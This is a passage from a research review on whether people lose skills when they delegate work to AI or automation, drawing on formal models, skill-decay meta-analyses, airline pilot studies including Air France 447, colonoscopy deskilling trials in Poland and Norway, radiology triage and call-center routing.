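These results do not require skill to fall to zero, which matters because few people forget a trade completely. In the table, steady-state loss occurs with skill at 0.88. The two extremes in Huang and Vishnoi's model also remain if unused skill stops falling at a floor below the AI's skill. With an AI at 0.9 and a floor of 0.5, the low outcome becomes skill of 0.5 with full delegation, and the saddle point moves from 5% delegation to 11%. If people always retained more skill than the AI had, they would always take the work back. A floor high enough to prevent full delegation to today's AI may therefore be too low to prevent it with a better one.

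The lock-in in Lambiotte's model is more sensitive to a floor. In the version where people only slightly prefer to copy higher earners, repeating the calculation with a floor of 0.5 instead of zero raises the point of return from about 0.29 to 0.64. AI-assisted work worth 0.6 could then no longer lock in a population that wanted to give up AI, because people who gave it up would start from at least 0.5.

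The models also differ in whether people learn anything from the AI's work. Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces skill on balance, and they limit their conclusions to cases where AI replaces thinking. Huang and Vishnoi test a version in which people learn from the AI's output. If this learning is as strong as forgetting and the AI's skill is 0.9, a person who delegates everything ends with a skill of 0.45 instead of zero, so the low outcome improves but does not disappear. Learners who are better than the AI can also decline towards its level.

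Research on calculators gives some reason to doubt that delegation necessarily erodes skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But students also have teachers and exercises, which office workers approving AI output may not have.

The simplification that matters most for routing is treating many skills as one. Huang and Vishnoi simulate a version with two skills and still find two extremes, but every task uses both skills and a single share of delegation applies to all tasks, so a handler cannot practise liability claims while the AI decides motor claims. If each kind of claim required a separate skill, the one-skill model would apply to each, and a handler could become an expert in liability while losing all skill in motor. Any carry-over between kinds of claim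 would reduce the loss. Caosun and Aral add that people may gain new skills, such as designing systems or evaluating AI output, while they lose old ones, but their model does not count these gains.

### No fit to real workers yet

Huang and Vishnoi, Caosun and Aral, and Lambiotte did not fit their models to records of real people at work. Huang and Vishnoi show how this could be done, using an invented dataset of four periods with 50 tasks each, in which a learner's delegation rises from 20% to 38% and skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60. They estimate a forgetting strength of about 2.4 from this dataset, but because the data are invented, the estimate is not evidence about actual forgetting. The seven years in the table and the four months in Lambiotte's example also follow from assumed rates. Only measurements of how skills fade could replace those assumptions.

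*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) models general reasoning instead of skill at a task. It describes irreversible decline caused by AI as a hypothesis and an open empirical question. Permanent loss is also a hypothesis in the other models. They show that it can follow from fairly ordinary assumptions about practice, but they do not establish how often those assumptions hold.

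A proper test would need to measure skill on randomly chosen tasks done without AI. Huang and Vishnoi point out that the tasks people choose to do themselves are not a fair sample, and that someone who delegates everything provides no sample. Their account would be weakened if early reliance on AI had no effect on later skill among people who started at the same level, or if better AI did not lower the amount of delegation at which people begin to lose skill.

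## How quickly do unused skills fade, and what happened to pilots?

Huang and Vishnoi, Caosun and Aral, and Lambiotte all had to assume how fast people forget. Psychologists have measured this for more than a century, usually by training people on a task and testing them again after a break. The best-known summary is a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 53 articles on skills as different as typing and memorising nonsense syllables. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, redid the analysis with studies from the same period but kept only skills that involve movement.

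The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the number of results behind each figure in brackets. A loss of one standard deviation takes someone who was average at the end of training down to what was then the 16th percentile.

| Time without practice | All skills (Arthur and colleagues) | Accuracy in skills involving movement (Tatel) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 1.01 (89) | 0.13 (91) |
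| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| Over a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Each row contains different studies of different tasks, so the column for all skills doesn't show how any one skill fades. This is why people in that column seem to lose more in two weeks than in three months. Overall, longer gaps went with larger losses (a correlation of 0.51), but the figure for more than a year comes from only three results.

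The most recent large meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pools 1,344 results from 457 reports, again only for skills with a physical component. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month without practice, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. Both losses are faster than in Caosun and Aral's worked example, where a worker who hands everything to the AI loses half their skill in about 28 months.

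The measured rates are averages over very different cases. In Tatel's data, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy loss between results. Accuracy faded more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and more slowly when people had even occasional chances to perform the task. Nearly half of the gaps were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. The straight line fitted to these data implies that people lose all their gains in accuracy soon after 15 months and then become less accurate than when they began. The studies also measure loss from the end of training, so they are a poor guide to how quickly skills fade in someone who has done a job for twenty years.

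### Which skills fade faster, and how fast they return

Arthur and colleagues found larger losses on mental tasks (1.15 standard deviations) than on physical ones (0.75). This difference matters for the contract lawyer, whose skill is almost entirely mental and so falls outside the newer meta-analysis.

Evidence closer to office work is thinner. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of 111 results from training relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations. There was almost no loss within a day and a loss of 0.24 to 0.84 after longer gaps, with no clear linear relation to the length of the gap. No gap exceeded 180 days, so the analysis cannot show what happens to a lawyer who stops drafting for five years. Some skills that people learn briefly and seldom use fade badly. Tatel cites a study in which only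 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

Relearning is usually faster than learning, but the evidence for how much faster is old and limited. In 1906 the psychologist Swift reported learning to type over 50 days of practice, stopping for just over two years, and then retraining for 11 days. Other early researchers ran similar tests of typing and juggling on themselves or a few colleagues. After the break, people typically performed worse than when they had stopped, but they relearned the skill in less time than it had first taken to learn. One researcher retested his own typing after 25 years and again after 50.

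The speed of relearning matters a great deal in Lambiotte's model, but modern studies rarely measure it separately. People often relearn a skill during tests of how much they have kept, which makes the loss look smaller than it was.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Aviation provides the best test of what happens to experts who supervise a machine, because pilots learned to fly by hand and then spent years watching an autopilot do it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. US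 rules reflect this difference by letting a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but only six months before losing the right to fly on instruments.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. They turned off different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter on a real flight, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

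The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot where to steer, turned off. Yet when they flew that way on arrival, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. After abandoning a landing, they did worse with some of the automation still on, missing 38% of their speed targets when they steered by hand with the flight director's help, compared with 6% when they used the basic instruments alone.

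The pilots had more trouble navigating by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them had been practising. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune and follow a beacon, so they remembered how the equipment worked. But seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. One pilot made no such errors. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of where the aircraft is and should be going is "flat-out intellectual work".

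The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. This part of the experiment most closely resembles overseeing an AI that is confidently wrong.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their heading |
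| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not compare instruments, even though the correct altitude and heading were shown elsewhere in the cockpit. In the airspeed failure, half of the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better.

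Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer handles it lose the habit of following it. The correlation fits this explanation, but it would also appear if some pilots were more distractible than others, with or without automation.

A larger gap in the evidence is that nobody had tested these pilots years earlier, and the experiment had no comparison group that still navigated by beacon. Their weakness at navigation could be lost skill or skill that was never as strong as they remembered, though all 16 reported considerable early training in it. The results still conflict with part of Bainbridge's argument. She expected experienced operators who had only monitored a plant to control it like novices, but these pilots still handled the aircraft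 like experienced pilots and were weak at cognitive tasks such as navigation.

### Does recent practice make the difference?

Two other studies used more sensitive measures of hand-flying and did find weaknesses. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator. They had to fly an instrument approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then abandon the landing when they could not see the runway. Examiners judged 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker than the rest. They had all just passed their regular licence check.

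The number of approaches the pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well they did, but their total flying hours did not. They had averaged only three such approaches. Those who had flown more of them held a steadier airspeed (a correlation of 0.44) and made smaller corrections. Ebbatson ran more than 70 such comparisons, of which three or four would pass the usual statistical test by chance. Twelve passed for recent practice and six for hand-flying over a whole career, so the link with recent practice is better supported.

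However, pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand, and those who are good at it may choose to do it more. Haslbeck and Hörmann avoided some of this difficulty in *Flying the Needles* (2016) by comparing groups with different working patterns. They had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, grouped by rank and by whether they flew short-haul or long-haul. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path. Whether pilots flew short-haul or long-haul predicted performance better than rank did, and recent practice predicted it better than total experience or time since flight school. Their later analysis, *Stirring the Pot*, again linked skill to recent practice, especially among long-haul pilots.

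This is good evidence that practice matters, although none of these studies followed the same pilots over time, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in age or in the aircraft they know. The results also conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they first appear to. Casner's pilots flew with all engines working and made few errors that exceeded a fairly generous threshold. Ebbatson gave pilots a harder task and measured small variations in speed and control movements. A pilot can lose some precision long before making a dangerous error, and that loss is most likely to matter in a demanding emergency.

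### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls raised the nose until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although its airspeed readings had become valid again within about a minute.

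In its 2012 final report, France's official accident investigator, the BEA, describes a more complicated failure than the loss of skills to automation that people often blame for the accident. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they never recognised the stall. Surprise disrupted their work together. The displays made matters worse. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computer rejected it, and could start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The flight director also disappeared and came back, at times with cues to keep the nose up.

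The investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in hand-flying at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. If so, part of the problem was never-skilling, meaning that the airline had never taught them these skills, and restoring old skills would not have fixed it.

The accident shows that a qualified crew can lose a flyable aircraft when the automation suddenly disconnects. It cannot show that the same pilots would have saved the aircraft if they had flown more by hand, because nobody knows how they would have performed earlier in their careers. One crash also cannot show how common such failures are. The BEA examined 13 other flights on which highly automated A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising, and those crews kept control. In Casner's simulator study, half of the pilots also struggled with false airspeed readings, which makes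 the crash less surprising, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose when they first got the stall warning.

### What regulators did about it

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. It warned that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly. European regulators gave similar advice that year. The alert was only a recommendation, but a rule the FAA adopted that November required airlines to train pilots in full stalls, recovery from upsets and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

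The FAA issued another alert in 2017 and a much fuller advisory circular on flight path management in 2022. The circular covers hand-flying, managing automation, and monitoring the flight. That breadth makes sense because Casner and colleagues found that navigation and diagnosis skills had declined most. They also thought that steering by hand while following a flight director probably would not keep a pilot's instrument scanning sharp. An airline could meet a target for hours of hand-flying while giving its pilots almost no practice in navigation or diagnosis.

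It is hard to say whether any of this worked. In 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA lacked a sufficient process for assessing pilots' manual flying and monitoring skills, and could not readily determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without those figures, the FAA could not tell whether its first alert had changed anything. No published evaluation appears to have compared pilots' skills before and after the guidance or the training rule. Accident rates cannot show whether these measures worked, because fatal airline accidents are rare and many other things affect them.

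### The losses against the gains

Skill loss is only one of automation's effects on flying. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) cites a Boeing analysis in which aircraft with a newer type of autopilot were safer than the previous generation of aircraft. It also cites evidence that a growing share of accidents involves the way pilots interact with automation. Both can be true if other kinds of accident fall faster. Suppose that accidents fall from ten per ten million flights to two, while accidents involving confusion over automation stay at one. The share involving confusion then rises from 10% to 50%, even though the overall accident rate falls by 80%.

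Newer aircraft also had better engines and better warnings of terrain and other traffic, so automation doesn't explain all of the improvement in safety. Still, an airline that banned autopilots to preserve pilots' skills would almost certainly make flying more dangerous. It is also uncertain whether hand-flying helps pilots spot faults, since van den Eijkel and colleagues found that it did not clearly speed up detection. The practical choice in aviation has been how much manual practice to add to automated flying, and the insurer that sends its motor claims to an AI may face a similar choice.

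### How pilots differ from people who check AI

Pilots have protections that most people who check AI output lack. Regulators license them, and airlines test them regularly in simulators. These tests set a minimum standard, though a pilot can pass with noticeably poorer handling than colleagues, as Ebbatson's weaker pilots show. Claims handlers usually face no equivalent checks. If their judgement of motor claims declines, nobody may notice until they make a costly mistake.

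Most pilots also still fly by hand sometimes. Ebbatson's pilots flew an average of three approaches a month by hand, while a claims handler whose motor claims all go to an AI decides no motor claims at all. The aviation studies mostly compare people who practise a little with people who practise more, so they may understate how much skill people lose when they stop practising altogether.

A lawyer checking a draft usually has more time than a pilot in an emergency, but may get less warning. The autopilot on Flight 447 alerted the crew when it disconnected, whereas a language model gives no such alert when it leaves out a clause. Checking a draft is therefore more like dealing with Casner's false instrument readings than taking over in an emergency. Pilots mostly noticed the false readings, but they had conflicting instruments to compare, while a draft contract with a missing clause can be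 consistent throughout.

The most important difference is that people new to the work haven't yet learned to do it themselves. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings assume pilots first mastered flying by hand, and that cutting back this training could make the findings invalid. All 16 of their pilots had considerable training in hand-flying before automation took over most of it. A junior lawyer who begins by approving AI drafts has no comparable training in drafting, and is in some ways closer to the co-pilots of Flight 447, who had never trained to fly by hand at the altitude where they had to do it.

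## Do doctors get worse at working without AI after using it?

None of the aviation studies tested the same pilots before and after automation took over most of their flying. Researchers can make this comparison with doctors, because AI reached many hospitals only recently and some already kept records of how much each doctor found. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps.

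### What the AI does on the screen

Adenomas are the polyps that matter most, since they can turn into cancer over five to ten years. Doctors miss 10% to 20% of them, according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals therefore track the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Each extra percentage point is associated with a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer appearing after the examination.

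The AI analyses the video while the doctor slowly withdraws the camera. It draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor still steers and judges whether the marked spot is a real polyp. The doctor also has to bring every fold of the bowel into view, since the software can mark only what the camera shows.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been less impressive. At Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit did not keep the system.

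### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived (795) and the three months after (648).

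The share of patients in whom doctors working without AI found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not) were 0.69 times what they had been, with a confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

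The result depends heavily on a few people. The five women among the doctors went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one.

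### What else changed in those months

Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, early in the study's second period. This freed appointments for other patients, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that a heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or with less time.

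The extra patients came off waiting lists, and they may have had fewer adenomas to find. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but also had more men, which would raise it. More than a third of all patients had no recorded reason for the examination. The study also has no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, and doctors generally find more adenomas when they withdraw it more slowly.

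The colonoscopies done with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI made up for only half the loss. But both later figures would be low even without any loss of skill if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were rushed.

Doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports another objection from critics, that a real loss of skill should have reduced this number too. The objection is weaker than it sounds because advanced adenomas are so rare in these data that the confidence interval allows for a fall of nearly half. They also tend to be larger, so a doctor who had begun to search less carefully would probably miss small adenomas first.

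### Lost skill or a change of habit

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. Research on skill decay gives that doubt some support. On average, physical skills take more than three months to fade by half even without practice, and these doctors still did almost half their colonoscopies without AI.

Doctors' habits could change much faster than their skills. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to mark possible polyps may keep waiting when it is off. That doctor could still recognise a polyp but would not be looking for one properly. A reminder that the AI is off might help such a doctor more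 than extra practice.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the Polish study's findings more favorably in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They call the change skill reallocation. When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into scanning each frame and more into exposing hidden folds or judging what they find. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the AI is missing or misleading. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure those other tasks, so it cannot show that doctors got better at them. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

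### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

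| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed | Odds after removal compared with before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| All 13 | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither group was significantly better or worse after it was turned off. Among the experienced doctors, three found more than before and three found less.

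Pedersen and colleagues correctly conclude that they observed no deskilling, but the trial could have missed a fairly large loss. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, a loss of about five percentage points and nearly as large as the six-point fall in Poland. For all 13 doctors together, the interval allows for a fall of four points. The trial makes a lasting collapse in skill unlikely, but it does little to rule out a loss of two or three points, which would still matter across thousands of patients.

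The two studies' results also conflict less than their headlines. The Polish interval and the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, although the best Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside the Norwegian interval. If AI had the same effect in both countries, chance would produce a gap this wide about 7% of the time.

The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. Their raw rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because three of the seven, all with below-average rates, did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for differences between doctors, but the results table does not list it as adjusted for differences between patients. In the last phase, these doctors' patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which are associated with finding more polyps. The doctors also had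 about 17 more months of experience by then. These advantages could hide a small loss from using AI.

### Why the two studies may differ

The most important difference is when the researchers measured unassisted work. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the AI has gone, which fits a change of habit better than a loss of knowledge. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says more research is needed to confirm the phenomenon, Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

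The two measurements also apply to different practical situations. If a hospital's AI suddenly breaks down, its doctors are in the position of the Polish doctors, while a hospital that decides to abandon AI is closer to the Norwegian case. The Norwegian result is mildly encouraging because the doctors, unlike the people in Lambiotte's model, showed no sign of having to start again with almost no skill.

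The studies' different measures may also matter. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one left out every polyp under 5 millimetres. If doctors who are used to AI become careless mainly about tiny polyps, the Polish rate would fall and the Norwegian rate would barely change. That would also explain why the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before. But the Norwegian measure is rougher, because the doctors estimated polyp sizes themselves and the count included some polyps that were not adenomas.

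The experienced Norwegian doctors averaged about 180 colonoscopies each with AI, against about 39 per doctor in the Polish data, which leave out each centre's first 100 procedures after the AI arrived. If skill declined simply with the amount of AI use, Norway should have seen the larger fall. But the experienced Norwegians found no more with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues think some may have been averse to using it. If those doctors ignored the AI's boxes, they had no reason to start depending on them.

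The two studies also used different AI systems. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials and estimates that the system used in Poland raises adenoma detection by 26% and the one used in Norway by 15%. The intervals overlap, so the choice of system may be a minor factor. One study had six experienced doctors and the other had 19, so ordinary variation between individuals could explain much of the difference in results.

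A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), resembles the Polish one in design. It followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Between 2021 and 2023, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. So regular use of AI alongside unassisted work does not always lower detection. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and without a comparison group that never used AI, the study cannot show whether they would have improved more without it.

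Even three years is short compared with a career. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, not an AI, for more than a decade. By the time they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Other specialties

Outside colonoscopy, researchers have mostly measured how doctors perform with AI, not how they perform unaided after getting used to it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) looked for studies of doctors' unassisted performance after using AI and included only one, the Polish study. Sánchez chose studies selectively and did not include the Norwegian or Japanese results, so the review doesn't prove that no other studies exist. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling and that the concern comes from theory and other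 kinds of imaging.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) addresses the question more directly. It reports a year-long study of clinicians who used an AI system to plan radiation treatment for cancer, with particular attention to the erosion of skill. Because its methods were qualitative, the study can show how the clinicians' work and worries changed, but it cannot measure how much worse they would plan without AI.

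AI designed to teach can also make people better at working without it. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, learners practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert would follow. They outperformed a control group in tests without the guidance. This doesn't show whether AI that does the searching for trainees also improves their unaided work, a question that *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* calls the priority for future research.

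### Doctors misled while the AI is on

Many studies cited in discussions of deskilling are about automation bias. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Even doctors trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which detection fell when readers merely expected support from an AI. These are serious failures of oversight, but a doctor whom the AI misleads may still be able to read the same scan well without it.

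Experience does not reliably protect people either. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) describes an experiment with 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Some did meaningfully worse with AI than without it, and neither years of experience nor subspecialty predicted which ones.

Changes over time are more suggestive but harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracks 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs over twelve years at one large hospital system. In the first year after the AI arrived, they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and disagreement then fell sharply. They may have learned when the AI was right or stopped checking, and their own ability to find clots may even have declined. It is impossible to distinguish these explanations without scans that the radiologists read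 unaided.

### When AI clears the normal scans

A colonoscopy system marks the screen, but the doctor still examines every patient. Some imaging systems decide which scans a person reads, which makes them a form of task allocation. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people with diabetes in which an AI checked photographs of the eye for damage and gave results without a specialist's review. It detected 87.2% of those who had eye disease. In a clinic that worked this way, specialists would see only the patients the AI flagged, so they would not see the one in eight people with eye disease whom it missed.

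The largest trial is Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews. In it, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and radiologists read most of them once instead of twice. They did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than without it (1.76), so the extra detection did not come with more missed cancers.

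This is good evidence for the AI-supported service as a whole, but those outcomes do not include how well the radiologists would read without AI after years of working this way. Readings fell by 44%, from two per mammogram to about 1.1, so radiologists still saw ordinary mammograms as well as suspicious ones. Most mammograms no longer had a second reader, whose disagreement can show the first reader what they missed. Whether each radiologist got less practice overall depends on whether the service used the saved time to examine more women.

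Letting AI clear scans without a human reader would change the mix of cases much more. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a month, 700 normal and 300 abnormal. The AI clears 500 as normal, but five of those are actually abnormal.

| | Normal | Abnormal | Share abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scans | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Cleared by AI | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| Read by radiologists | 205 | 295 | 59% |

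The radiologists lose hardly any practice with abnormal scans, unlike the claims handler who stopped seeing motor claims. They may even stay more alert, since they would have less of the problem Bainbridge described, of watching a display where little happens. But they see less than a third of the normal scans, and those are mainly the odd-looking ones that the AI did not clear. Anyone checking the scans the AI cleared would need to know how much healthy scans vary to find five subtle abnormalities among 500, and they would be doing this after a month in which more than half of the scans they read were abnormal.

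The hospital would also be slow to discover the AI's mistakes. If a radiologist re-read a random 50 of the cleared scans each month, the sample would include an AI error about once every two months, and the radiologist might miss it. According to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to keep evaluating the AI systems they already use.

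It is uncertain whether radiologists would get worse at recognising normal scans if AI handled those scans. The colonoscopy studies and MASAI provide little evidence, because doctors still examined every colonoscopy patient and a person still read every mammogram. A hospital could find out by having the same radiologists read a fixed set of ordinary scans without AI, once before introducing such a system and every year afterwards. Hospitals can also partly control which cases radiologists see. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* describes software that assigns scans to trainees based on what they have already seen, so that each gets a balanced range.

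## What do call centers and similar work show about routing and skill?

Software that decides which cases a person sees is still new in hospitals, but call centers have used it for more than twenty years. Research on call routing mostly covers waiting times and costs, so the evidence on skill comes from trials of AI tools and studies of how workers' speed changes with the mix of their work.

### How a call reaches an agent

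*Dynamic Scheduling of a Parallel-Server Queueing System* (2026) describes skill-based routing, in which a company sorts callers by what they need and agents (the people who answer calls) by what they can handle, and software matches them as calls arrive. *Demonstration of effective UCB-based routing in skill-based queues on real-world data* (2025) uses records from a US bank that worked this way between 2001 and 2003. On an average weekday, about 1,200 agents in 47 skill groups took around 50,000 calls, and by the end of 2002 the bank distinguished 17 types of customer.

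Routing by past success also compares how well different agents do on the same type of call. *Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) cites work from 2005 and 2007 in which the router accounts for differences in agents' chances of resolving a call. The study of the bank's records tests a method that learns which agents are good at which types of call while it routes. *Learning payoffs while routing in skill-based queues* (2024), part of a collaboration with the Dutch telecoms company KPN, has the same aim. These are models and tests on old records, so they don't show how many companies route calls by results or what happens to their agents' skills.

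Efficiency alone gives a company little reason to train agents broadly. *Minimising Numbers of Losses and Abandonments in Small Call Centres* (2023) reports a simulation by Wallace and Whitt in which limited cross-training was almost as efficient as training every agent in every skill. A few agents who can switch queues can handle most backlogs.

Many companies now use a chatbot to resolve simple requests and pass the rest to human agents. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that chatbots could resolve 30% to 40% of inquiries in most consumer settings, and newer systems can probably do more. Suppose 20 agents handle 1,000 contacts a day, and each gets 25 simple ones and 25 hard ones. A chatbot then resolves 350 of the simple ones. If the company cuts its staff to 13, each remaining agent still handles 50 contacts, but about 38 are now hard and 12 simple. Hard contacts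 take longer, so the real number would be lower. The remaining agents get more practice at hard problems than before, while the seven who were cut get none.

### Agents who lost their AI for a few hours

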